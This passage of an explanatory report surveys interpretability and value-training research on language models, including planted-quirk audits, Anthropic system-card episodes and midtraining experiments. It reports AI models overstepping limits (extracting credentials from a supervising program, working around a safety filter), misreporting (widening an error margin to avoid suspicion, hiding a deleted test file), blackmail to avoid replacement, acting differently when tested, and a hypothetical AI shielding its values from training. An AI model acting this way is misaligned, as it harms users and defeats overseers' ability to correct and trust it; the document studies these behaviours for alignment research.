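Mixing unrelated data into training can make a model harder or easier to read. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on added unrelated data and the other trained without it. The added data made an activation verbalizer clearly less accurate in two pairs and clearly more accurate in two others. Their larger study covered 61 models with harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the tools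 still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others.

Quirks added by the training method closest to ordinary development were usually among the hardest for the tools to find. Szablewski and colleagues changed some of the data for one of the model's original training stages, in which it learns to prefer one reply over another, rather than adding a quirk to a finished model. An investigator using the verbalizer identified these quirks in about 11 per cent of trials on average, compared with 41 per cent across all the directly trained models. The rate was also low, at about 16 per cent, for quirks that models had learned by imitating another model's replies. SAEs gave so little valid evidence that the team left them out of the main results.

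These models have only about a billion weights, and the researchers changed only one stage of training. They expect quirks from earlier stages to be harder to find, because the evidence would be more spread out, but they haven't tested this. The best results also depended on comparing a model with an earlier version that hadn't learned the quirk. A developer looking for a value that formed gradually has no comparison that isolates it as well, because earlier versions of the model also differ in many other ways.

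More realistic models can be easier to interpret. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reanalysed 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation ρ = 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match). Fine-tuning can damage a model, and that damage may itself make a quirk harder to find. The pattern also varied with the behaviour. Among models trained to give biased medical answers, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about racial bias in those with better medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in those that had kept more of their conversational ability.

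An auditor may fail to identify a fine-tuned model's objective because the model has no coherent one. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models often take incompatible positions on the same topic when asked repeatedly, whereas leading commercial models rarely do.

Finding a planted objective is weak evidence that the same tools would find values a model learned in ordinary training, and failing to find one doesn't prove that they wouldn't. Auditors also have a harder task than someone looking for a known concept such as honesty, because they don't know what to look for and many of the models have been trained to mislead them.

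The maze network is a useful exception because its goals formed over the whole of its training rather than being planted afterwards. Its tendency to move towards the cheese depended on at least 11 channels and on other mechanisms that the team couldn't identify, and it competed with an unintended tendency to move towards the corner. The mechanisms behind a language model's honesty could easily be messier. If they are, a developer might find a direction that does represent honesty and still miss much of what determines whether the model tells the truth.

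## What developers have found inside deployed models

A commercial language model acquires its values throughout its training, as the maze network acquired its goals, and usually only its developer can examine its internals. All the findings about Claude in this section come from its developer, Anthropic. Outsiders can't check most of them because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. The findings are case evidence, often from a few episodes that Anthropic selected, and many concern early model versions that customers never used.

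### Overreaching actions in Claude Mythos Preview

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes what was active inside early versions of the model when they pursued a user's goal in ways the user would not have wanted. Its researchers used SAE features, an activation verbalizer and emotion directions like those of Sofroniew and colleagues.

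In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model said it lacked the credentials, and the user replied that the model had done this before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model began inspecting running programs, and one for unsafe or risky code peaked when it suggested tools for reading the memory. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback were also active.

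Anthropic speculates that the drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. The features are reasonable evidence that the model represented the risk, but Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model represented its actions as wrong.

In a second episode, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then left an opening for the user to add the permission later. Features for secrecy and evasion became active, although the text mentioned neither. The verbalizer's output, however, described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Without the verbalizer, someone might have concluded from those features that the model knew it was misbehaving.

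In another, rare case, the model concealed how it had found the answer to a task. It had been told not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted the answer and widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared, which suggests that the model found it by accident. Features for avoiding suspicion became active next. The model had already written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so the features mostly confirmed what anyone could read in its reasoning.

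Anthropic also used features to monitor training. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1 per cent relative to a comparison set, then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing became active. Anthropic never trained directly on these readings, so whether they would stay reliable under that pressure is untested. However, it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor had found, so training was not completely independent of the monitor.

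In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. If this claim rests on the same kinds of evidence as before, "aware" means that the model represents the transgression, not necessarily that it cares about it.

### A risk feature that could restrain the model

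Astral Codex Ten reports that suppressing a feature for unsafe code made Mythos Preview more aggressive, because the model could no longer form thoughts such as "This is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it." A developer might have expected suppression to make the model safer, on the assumption that the feature causes it to write unsafe code.

In the system card's episode with the missing credentials, by contrast, Anthropic found that suppressing the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model less likely to search for credentials. The model didn't consider inspecting the running programs and worked on the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misconduct more frequent, but at higher strengths the model tended to refuse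 instead.

Anthropic suggests that the feature both makes the model consider a risky action and carries a negative connotation that can trigger a refusal. Invented numbers show how suppressing the feature and strengthening it could both reduce the same behaviour. Suppose the model normally considers the risky action in 80 per cent of attempts and refuses in 10 per cent of those, so it goes ahead in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of attempts. With the feature suppressed, it considers the action in 10 per cent of attempts and never refuses, so it goes ahead in 10 per cent. With the feature strengthened, it considers the action in 95 per cent of attempts but refuses in 90 per cent of those, so it goes ahead in 9.5 per cent.

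The evidence for the negative connotation is that the ten emotion directions closest to the feature's direction were all for unpleasant, intense emotions. The closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The cosine similarities were at most 0.13, which is a small overlap, but two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

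The feature's name was correct, since it did respond to unsafe code, but the name wasn't enough to predict what the feature would do. Astral Codex Ten's version could still be true in other situations. If a user proposes the risky action, the model doesn't need the feature to think of it, so suppressing the feature might remove only the restraint. Features for values could also work either way. A feature for deception might help a model deceive, or help it notice that it is about to deceive someone and stop.

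The card reports one case in which suppressing a concept made conduct worse. The concept was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The verbalizer or the model's own words showed signs of it in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in behavioural tests, compared with about 0.3 per cent in ordinary sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic suppressed three related directions, for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Misconduct increased modestly, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Steering with unrelated directions, built from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller or insignificant effects.

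Mythos Preview's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to depend slightly on recognising the tests. The effect may be larger than this experiment shows because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody knows how much of the model's evaluation awareness the suppression removed. It is also unclear how well the tools measure this awareness. One tool was a direction computed from prompts that did or didn't mention a test, and its results matched the verbalizer's only weakly on which transcripts showed awareness.

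Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often shifted during post-training, and it couldn't trace changes in the model's behaviour to particular features becoming stronger or weaker. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes explained these changes better.

### Desperation, calm and blackmail

The most detailed published evidence of how a concept inside a commercial model affects its conduct concerns emotions rather than values. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it played Alex, a company's AI assistant. Alex learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of trials.

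The researchers steered the model with emotion directions at strengths of up to a tenth of an activation's usual length. Strengthening the "desperate" direction substantially increased blackmail, and suppressing it reduced blackmail. The "calm" direction had the opposite effects. When they suppressed "calm" most strongly, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair. This didn't count as blackmail because it gave Kyle no chance to prevent the disclosure, so a researcher who looked only at the blackmail rate could have thought the model's behavior had improved when it had become worse.

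They also compared six versions of the scenario, running each one 50 times. The "desperate" reading tended to be higher in the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model began its reply. The direction therefore passes a reading test and part of the dependence test in this scenario. However, the scenario is artificial, and the team used an early version of the model because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it did not blackmail anyone.

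Anthropic found that steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it take destructive actions more often, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made these actions less frequent. The pleasant emotions made the model reason less before acting, so it was less likely to notice the risks. They were also more active before destructive actions in unsteered transcripts. The blackmail and file-deletion results come from different models and tasks, but keeping a model permanently calm to prevent blackmail might make it more willing to delete people's work.

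The evidence is too general to show that Claude was desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for separate representations of the assistant's emotions by generating conversations in which the human's and the assistant's emotions were chosen independently. They computed four sets of directions, one for each speaker's emotions during each speaker's turns. The directions for the current speaker's emotions were nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and so were the directions for the listener's emotions. The speaker directions were almost perpendicular to the listener directions.

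Claude represents the present speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, but the researchers found no directions reserved for Claude. The results were similar when they replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". They also found no lasting emotional state, only the emotion relevant to the text at that point. When Alex plans its blackmail, the "desperate" direction may work as it would for a desperate character in a novel. Steering shows that the direction affects the assistant's actions, which is what matters for safety. A direction for honesty could likewise represent the honesty of whoever is speaking, so strengthening it might also make Claude's fictional villains more truthful.

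*World Properties without World Models* (2026), an outside study, questions how much the readings show. It repeats the procedure with new stories and compares the resulting directions with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Averages of these vectors could also identify a story's emotion, including on new topics and when the writer was forbidden to name the emotion. This is because a story can avoid an emotion's name and still use many words that tend to appear near it. The published example for "desperate" does this by describing a man who has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest.

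The directions from stories beat vectors for the emotion words alone by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC, so some of what they capture goes beyond word associations. Still, a model could produce much of the decoding evidence without understanding emotions. Word associations poorly explain the Tylenol experiment, in which only the dose changed, and they don't explain the effects of steering.

### Natural language autoencoders

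*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) later described in full the method behind the verbalizer in the Mythos Preview card. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but it uses a passage of text in place of the list of active features. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone. As with an SAE, training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, so the verbalizer gets more reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The finished NLAs explained a share of 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance, calculated as one minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the mean activation.

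This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries that another Claude model had written. They also checked whether the verbalizer was passing information in a hidden code. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French only slightly worsened the reconstruction, so most of the information was in the meaning of the words.

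The most convincing result concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, and before the message contained any obvious clue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples combined a translated question with an untranslated answer. They could check this without interpreting any activations, and they later found such examples.

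In another experiment, the model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations. Steering with the difference between these activations at a single token produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction. The model's choice therefore depended on something close to what the NLA's description contained. The behaviour was fragile and didn't appear to occur in the public version of the model, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the test.

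NLAs also make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of the NLAs' claims about the model's input text were false, and that more training didn't reduce this share. For example, an NLA describing a passage about Korean history might name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. Researchers can check claims about the input against the text itself, but they have no such text for checking an NLA's description of what a model intends.

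This makes one of the Mythos Preview findings hard to judge. The model was told not to change any test files, but it deleted one and didn't mention this in its report. The verbalizer repeatedly described worries about how a grader would react, while the SAE showed no feature for graders. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer because the theme recurred so often, and suspects that the SAE's dictionary was too small. That is reasonable, but the verbalizer's descriptions could also have been based on the instructions, which mentioned a reward for passing the tests. Anthropic didn't test whether the supposed worry affected the model's behavior.

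An NLA can also miss a thought that the model states in its output. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected the suspicion. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply, which explains part of the gap. But even at tokens next to the written suspicion, the NLA's descriptions showed no sign of it. On other tests, the NLA detected evaluation awareness more often than the model expressed it. It detected this awareness in over 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested.

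### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the word "France", the lens measures how a small change in each number of a middle-layer activation would affect the model's tendency to say "France" later. Astral Codex Ten explains that the result for a single text can be misleading. For example, if a British writer is discussing the Napoleonic Wars, the concept of an enemy also makes "France" more likely.

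The solution is to average each neuron's effect over many texts. Suppose neuron 1 represents France and neuron 3 represents enemies. In the wartime text, separately raising each of three neurons by one unit changes the score for "France" by (2, 0, 1), and in 999 other texts the effects are (2, 0, 0). The average is (2, 0, 0.001), which is almost purely the direction for France. Repeating this for other words gives a set of directions that the researchers call the J-space. Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens accounts for what the remaining layers would do.

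When Claude is asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, "France" is active in its J-space, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers replace "France" with "China", Claude answers as though the tower were in China. The concept can therefore affect an answer without the model stating it. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

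This division resembles a theory of human consciousness in which a "global workspace" makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and reasoning. Two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, Dehaene and Naccache, commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Anthropic was still revising its paper at the time, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is useful outside criticism, but it isn't an independent replication. *J-Space*, an article on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. None of this work establishes whether Claude has experiences.

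### Values that never become words

The Jacobian lens could help find a value concept that is active inside a model but absent from its output. If "honesty" appeared in the J-space whenever Claude had an opportunity to lie, and replacing it with another concept made Claude lie more often, that would be good evidence that Claude's honesty depended on the concept. But the lens finds directions for words, and many values have no single word. The lens might show "fair" when the value is narrower, such as not changing the rules once a game has begun.

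The lens is even less suited to values that work automatically. Most honest people don't think about honesty when someone asks them the time. If Claude's honesty is a habit of this kind, it may bypass the J-space, as grammar and simple facts do. Testing whether Claude still tells the truth with the J-space blocked would help show whether its honesty is automatic, as long as the test doesn't require the reasoning that the block removes.

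An NLA isn't limited to single words, so it might describe the narrower kind of fairness. However, its training doesn't reward mentioning anything that is always present. Suppose every activation in a model scores 0.5 along a direction for concern about the user. The reconstructor can learn to add that 0.5 every time, so mentioning it in the description doesn't improve the reconstruction. A difference in means also misses a constant like this. A model's most constant values may therefore be the hardest to find with these tools.

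Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other interpretability tools can detect it. The choice of layer also matters. In a model trained to have a hidden objective, an NLA applied to activations just before the midpoint described the objective, while one applied two thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the resulting behaviours.

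A value may not exist as a separate concept in the activations. A network's weights could link recognizing a bribe directly to refusing it, without any representation of honesty. An NLA might then describe a bribe and a refusal, and the Jacobian lens might find the words "bribe" and "no", but neither would reveal a concept of honesty that a developer could strengthen. A researcher could still offer the network bribes, see that it refuses them, and trace which parts of the network the refusal depends on.

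## Training that gives a chosen concept more weight

A developer who can't find a network's concept of honesty may still be able to increase its influence on the network's behavior. Training strengthens the parts of a network that lower error or raise reward, even if nobody knows which parts those are. Developers can use a signal that correlates with the concept to reward the network or choose its training examples. They can also train it on documents that describe the value and give reasons for it. Or they can reserve part of the network for the concept before training starts, so that they know where it is.

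### Proxy matching

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) describes how proxy matching, Cannell's answer to Turner's argument about the genome, might work. Genes wire crude detectors in an older part of the brain. A newer part learns from experience and forms much better representations of the same things. When a crude detector and a learned circuit tend to fire together, the brain connects them, and the older part can then rely on the learned circuit.

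People may have such a detector for faces in the superior colliculus, a small region of the brainstem. Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, says it actually detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle. That could be good enough, because in a baby's surroundings that pattern is usually a face.

The match has to happen during a critical period, when the learned circuit exists and still resembles the crude detector. It also depends on normal surroundings. Cannell gives imprinting as an example of the failures we should expect. A gosling that hatches in front of a person can follow the person instead of a goose.

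Cannell wants an AI that cares about others. If it is trained among other agents, it has to predict what they want, so it will learn a model of their values. It is hard to connect that model to the AI's own decisions without knowing in advance where or when it will form. Designers could use a rough proxy for others' well-being to find the circuits that contain the model, since their activity would correlate with the proxy. Until then, the AI would need another motive to learn. Cannell suggests empowerment, which means keeping many options open, and he accepts that this motive is dangerous by itself. The AI would start out selfish and become altruistic by the end of training. He would test such designs in "simboxes", simulated worlds whose inhabitants know nothing about computers.

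### What would compute the proxy

Byrnes thinks proxy matching is on the right track, but he asked Cannell whether anyone could write the code for the proxy today, walk around town with it and check its output. Cannell suggested two ways to get such a proxy. One is to reverse-engineer human empathy, which seems to rely on cues such as facial expressions, gaze, tone of voice and blink rate. The other is to train an AI, use interpretability tools to locate its model of other agents' values, and copy those circuits into the next AI as a proxy. The copied circuits might be much better than anything a programmer could write, but someone would still have to locate the concept, even if only once.

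A handwritten proxy has to work without learning, because nothing else in the system could correct it, so it tends to be crude. In more recent work, Byrnes suggests that people recognise other people partly through innate responses to faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. These responses reliably pick out relatives and exclude bacteria. An AI with similar detectors might be indifferent to some people's suffering or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

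Byrnes has also suggested using human labels as the proxy. People would watch many YouTube videos and mark, second by second, good examples of human flourishing and moments when somebody says "human flourishing". A part of the AI would learn to predict these labels from the AI's internal activity as it processed the videos. Byrnes expects this part to connect most strongly to the AI's concept of flourishing, and somewhat to related concepts like happiness, love and wisdom. The developers would then reward the AI in proportion to this part's output. His 2023 plan required finding the neurons for flourishing, but this one would not, because learning to predict the labels would make the connection.

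He called this a lousy method with more than zero chance of working. A commenter objected that once the AI was in use, nobody could tell whether the trained part was judging new situations wrongly, and Byrnes agreed.

### When a look-alike fits better

Suppose the proxy is a smile detector, the target is people living well, and there is a look-alike concept, people looking cheerful. Measure all three across the training videos, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy correlates 0.6 with the target and 0.7 with the look-alike, and the target and the look-alike correlate 0.5 with each other. The AI's value function is

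V = w₁ × target + w₂ × look-alike,

and training chooses the two weights that minimise the squared difference between V and the proxy. The best weights satisfy

w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0.6
0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.7,

which gives w₁ = 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.33 and w₂ = 0.40/0.75 ≈ 0.53. The AI now values cheerful looks more than living well, although nobody wanted it to.

V still correlates more strongly with the target (0.79) than the proxy, the smile detector, does (0.6), because fitting discards everything in the proxy that is unrelated to either concept. Cannell hopes for this kind of improvement. However, V correlates even more strongly with the look-alike (0.92). If the proxy connected only to the concept that matched it best, the AI would value only cheerful looks.

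As with the direction that mixed flourishing with talk about flourishing, the mistake matters once the AI can raise one concept without the other. The AI then gains 0.53 by making people look one unit more cheerful, even if their lives are no better.

Developers could add videos that separate the concepts, such as a contented person absorbed in work with a blank face, or a miserable person smiling for a photograph. Suppose half of the new videos score 1 for the target and −1 for the look-alike, the other half score the reverse, and people label each one with its target score. The weights then depend on how much of the training data consists of these cases:

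| Share of separating cases | Weight on target | Weight on look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 10 per cent | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 20 per cent | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| One third | 0.73 | 0.13 |

The human labels are essential, because if the smile detector scored the new videos and responded to the two concepts as it did before, the weights would stay at 0.33 and 0.53. More varied data doesn't correct a proxy unless somebody also supplies better labels. People also have to think of the look-alike first, as researchers must when they choose examples for a probe. These figures only illustrate the problem, since a real network has many more than two concepts and may rely on whichever ones are easiest to use.

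Cannell proposes an AI that empowers people, because having more options helps them get whatever they want. Byrnes thinks this target is itself a look-alike. People want options so that they can use them up on things like fun, beauty and friendship, he argues, and an AI that valued the options themselves would have a reason to stop them. If automatic contracts worked better than trust, such an AI might remove people's capacity for friendship. Cannell answers that an AI that maximises people's options in 2048 would have no reason to stop people from using them in 2049, and that it could learn their short-term wishes separately. Byrnes accepts that a fixed date avoids this problem. But he expects any training procedure to produce an AI whose goal differs slightly from the target, so he thinks developers should ask whether they would be happy with the goal the AI would actually have.

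### Turner's diamonds

In 2022 Turner described in detail how fairly ordinary training might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. In his story, the AI ends up killing everyone. He allows this because he only wants to know whether developers could make an AI care about a chosen thing.

In Turner's proposal, the AI first learns to predict large amounts of data and to imitate people doing tasks in a simulation. Some of these people walk towards diamonds, and by the end of this stage the AI should have a concept of a diamond. The developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that aren't diamonds. Learning to approach diamonds is a small change for a network that already represents them, whereas a rule such as "approach shiny things" would earn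 penalties. Turner would do this before the AI understands that it is in training, so that it can't pretend to like diamonds to protect some other goal.

The tasks then get harder and include chess and complicated mazes, but each one still ends with a diamond nearby. The AI forms more advanced concepts as it learns, but because the diamond concept keeps leading to reward, training puts little pressure on the AI to replace it. Eventually the AI understands that there would be fewer diamonds if it stopped caring about them, so it starts to protect its values from further training.

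Turner thinks that values are made up of "shards", which become active in particular situations and influence decisions. The AI in his story also has shards for power, games and, weakly, human approval. He doesn't expect it to make as many diamonds as possible. He also doesn't think the developers need an exact definition of a diamond or perfect rewards, because the AI would aim for typical diamonds and a few mistaken rewards would only slightly strengthen other habits.

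One critic expected the AI to pick up a collection of related goals, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. Training it on tasks that require real thought would also reward goals that have nothing to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world. What the AI wanted after reflection would depend on how it resolved conflicts between these goals, and the strongest wouldn't necessarily win. For example, a person who loves mocking their opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it may decide that the unease was right.

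Turner agreed that the AI might form the wrong goal and considered this one of the main ways his plan could fail, but he thought fairly simple measures would probably prevent it. He was less worried about the additional goals because, if the AI cared strongly about diamonds when it began to reflect, it would reject any change that led to a future without them.

I expect his contrast cases to work much better for diamonds than for honesty, because a jeweller can tell a diamond from a sapphire.

 

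In training for honesty, the equivalent of a sapphire is a misleading statement that sounds frank, and labellers will miss some of these. Turner also suggests using interpretability tools to find the features that a diamond activates, then changing the training scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones.

### Documents that explain a value

Developers can also describe a value in words. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its general-purpose Claude models to have. Anthropic expects Claude to draw on human concepts by default, since Claude learned from human text. If it does, a document can refer to honesty by name without anyone needing to know where the network represents it.

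*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used documents of this kind to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model that can take actions does something harmful to further its own ends or its task. In tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Most of the alignment training for Claude 4 had used ordinary conversations without tools. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of this training on a smaller model, the misconduct fell only slightly and soon stopped falling, according to a shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

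Training on situations like the tests produced better test results. After training on artificial temptations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. It may have learned a concept that only resembles the intended one, such as avoiding blackmail in familiar kinds of stories.

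Anthropic had more success with examples called "difficult advice", and suspected that they worked because they taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. Documents about the constitution extended this idea. Anthropic also hoped that a detailed picture of Claude's character would allow training on a few traits to bring out the rest, and that the documents would improve the model's general idea of how AIs behave. Constitutional documents combined with stories about a well-behaved AI reduced agentic misalignment by more than a factor of three, but this figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the reasons in the documents and how much from the good examples in the stories.

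There is also an argument for teaching values early. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining lasts much longer.

For this reason, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses synthetic documents, written by a language model, to instil beliefs about values before later stages of training.

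### How little contrary data it takes

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such values survive. Midtraining comes between pretraining and the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk can either follow the Charter, a set of rules that gives priority to crews with fewer recent voyages and does not mention cost, or choose the cheapest crew.

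The researchers trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of clerk or the other. Both copies then learned the task from the same 8,192 examples, in which the Charter and the lowest price always pointed to the same crew. In test cases where the two conflicted, the model trained on documents about the Charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, while the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The examples fitted both motives equally well, so the difference came from the documents.

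Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. One model's rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent, and the other's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92 to 46 per cent. Baines and colleagues put the contrary data at 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, but either figure is less than 0.05 per cent of the 190 million tokens of documents.

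This result makes sense because only the 164 contrary examples, 2 per cent of the total, distinguished the motives. They worked like the separating videos in the calculation above, except that their labels matched the wrong concept. A few correct examples might have just as strong an effect, although in this experiment it was easier to push a model towards profit than towards the Charter.

The model that had mostly stopped following the Charter retained knowledge of its rules, and in conversation it endorsed them about as often as the model that followed them. It still had a concept of the Charter, but that concept no longer determined most of its choices. The researchers also varied how much more the Charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. Without contrary examples, the model kept following the Charter as the price rose, but with contrary examples it followed the Charter less and less.

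Documents only partly taught models the rules that the examples left out. Baines and colleagues trained models on examples that all favoured the Charter but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. Documents about the Charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing a clerk apply them. In a second experiment, on an imaginary version of Python, fine-tuning on some rules made models less likely to follow the others.

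The type of later training also mattered. In another Gemma model, training on documents about the Charter increased Charter-following by 34 points when the model then learned the task by imitation, but by only 8 points when it learned by reward and answered without reasoning first. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

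Most of these results come from one invented task and a single training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods. The other studies that Baines and colleagues review have mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues found improvements that extended to situations outside the training data and could persist through later training by reward. Researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when they trained models to reason, and that midtraining did not clearly improve results on more realistic tests.

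### Parameters reserved for a concept

Developers can also choose in advance where a network will learn something, using a method introduced in 2024. *Gradient Routing* builds on ordinary training, which calculates a gradient for each example to determine how much to change each weight. The method multiplies these changes by a mask that depends on the example, and most masks contain only ones and zeros. Suppose a text about honesty would change three weights by 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, and the developers have reserved the third weight for honesty. The mask (0, 0, 1) makes the changes 0, 0 and 0.4. The whole network still processes the text, but only the reserved weight changes.

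The mask controls which part of the network learns from the labelled texts, but it doesn't ensure that this region learns the intended concept. A region trained on texts about honesty might learn courtroom vocabulary instead. The rest of the network can also learn about honesty from unlabelled texts, and its decisions need not depend on the reserved region. Developers would know which region to ablate, but they would still need to ablate it and check whether the model became less honest.

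In July 2026 Anthropic announced related work on confining knowledge that has both harmful and harmless uses to modules that a developer can switch on or off. Separate modules suit dangerous knowledge because the model is meant to work without it. They are less suitable for values, because a value should influence decisions throughout the network, and if developers could switch off honesty with one module, so could anyone who stole the model.

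Some designs go further and include a layer that scores each input on concepts people have chosen and labelled. The later layers receive only those scores. Suppose a model that rates replies gives one a score of 0.9 for honesty and 0.4 for courtesy. If its final rating gives honesty a weight of 0.8 and courtesy a weight of 0.2, the reply's rating is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.80. A developer can read how much honesty counts and change it by editing one number.

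The weight on honesty is only as meaningful as the honesty score it multiplies. That score will reproduce any confusion in the labels, and the network may learn to encode unrelated information in tiny differences, such as between 0.90 and 0.91. A short list of concepts also contains too little information to write a good reply to most questions. Developers could add unnamed entries to the layer, but the network could then base its decisions on those entries and ignore honesty.

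### Searching and shaping compared

| | Searching a mature network | Shaping the training |
|---|---|---|
| When developers specify the concept | After training, using examples that they can revise cheaply | Before or during training, so a correction may require more training |
| What they must know about the network | Where and in what form it represents the concept | Little about its internals, unless they reserve a part for the concept |
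| How errors arise | The direction mixes several concepts, or the network doesn't use it | A look-alike earns the same reward, or later training overrides the value |
| How they check success | Reading, steering and ablation on unfamiliar inputs | Choices in situations where the intended value conflicts with its rivals |

Shaping has an advantage when a value has no single location in the network. Reward can strengthen all the connections that make a network refuse bribes, even if the network has no direction for honesty that a researcher could find.

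Success of this kind doesn't show what the network has learned. Before the conflicting cases, both clerks trained on the ambiguous examples would have chosen the same crews, one for the sake of the Charter and the other to save money. Baines and colleagues could tell them apart because they knew both motives and could write cases in which the two conflicted. A developer who doesn't know the rival motive can't write such cases, and might need to look inside the network to find that motive.

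## Training that uses a concept already located

If a developer suspected that a clerk was choosing crews by price instead of by the Charter, they could look for the direction that represents price and use it while training the clerk further. Steering a finished model works only while somebody keeps adding the direction, whereas further training puts the change into the weights. A located direction also comes from what the network has already learned, unlike a crude proxy or a reserved region.

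### Persona vectors

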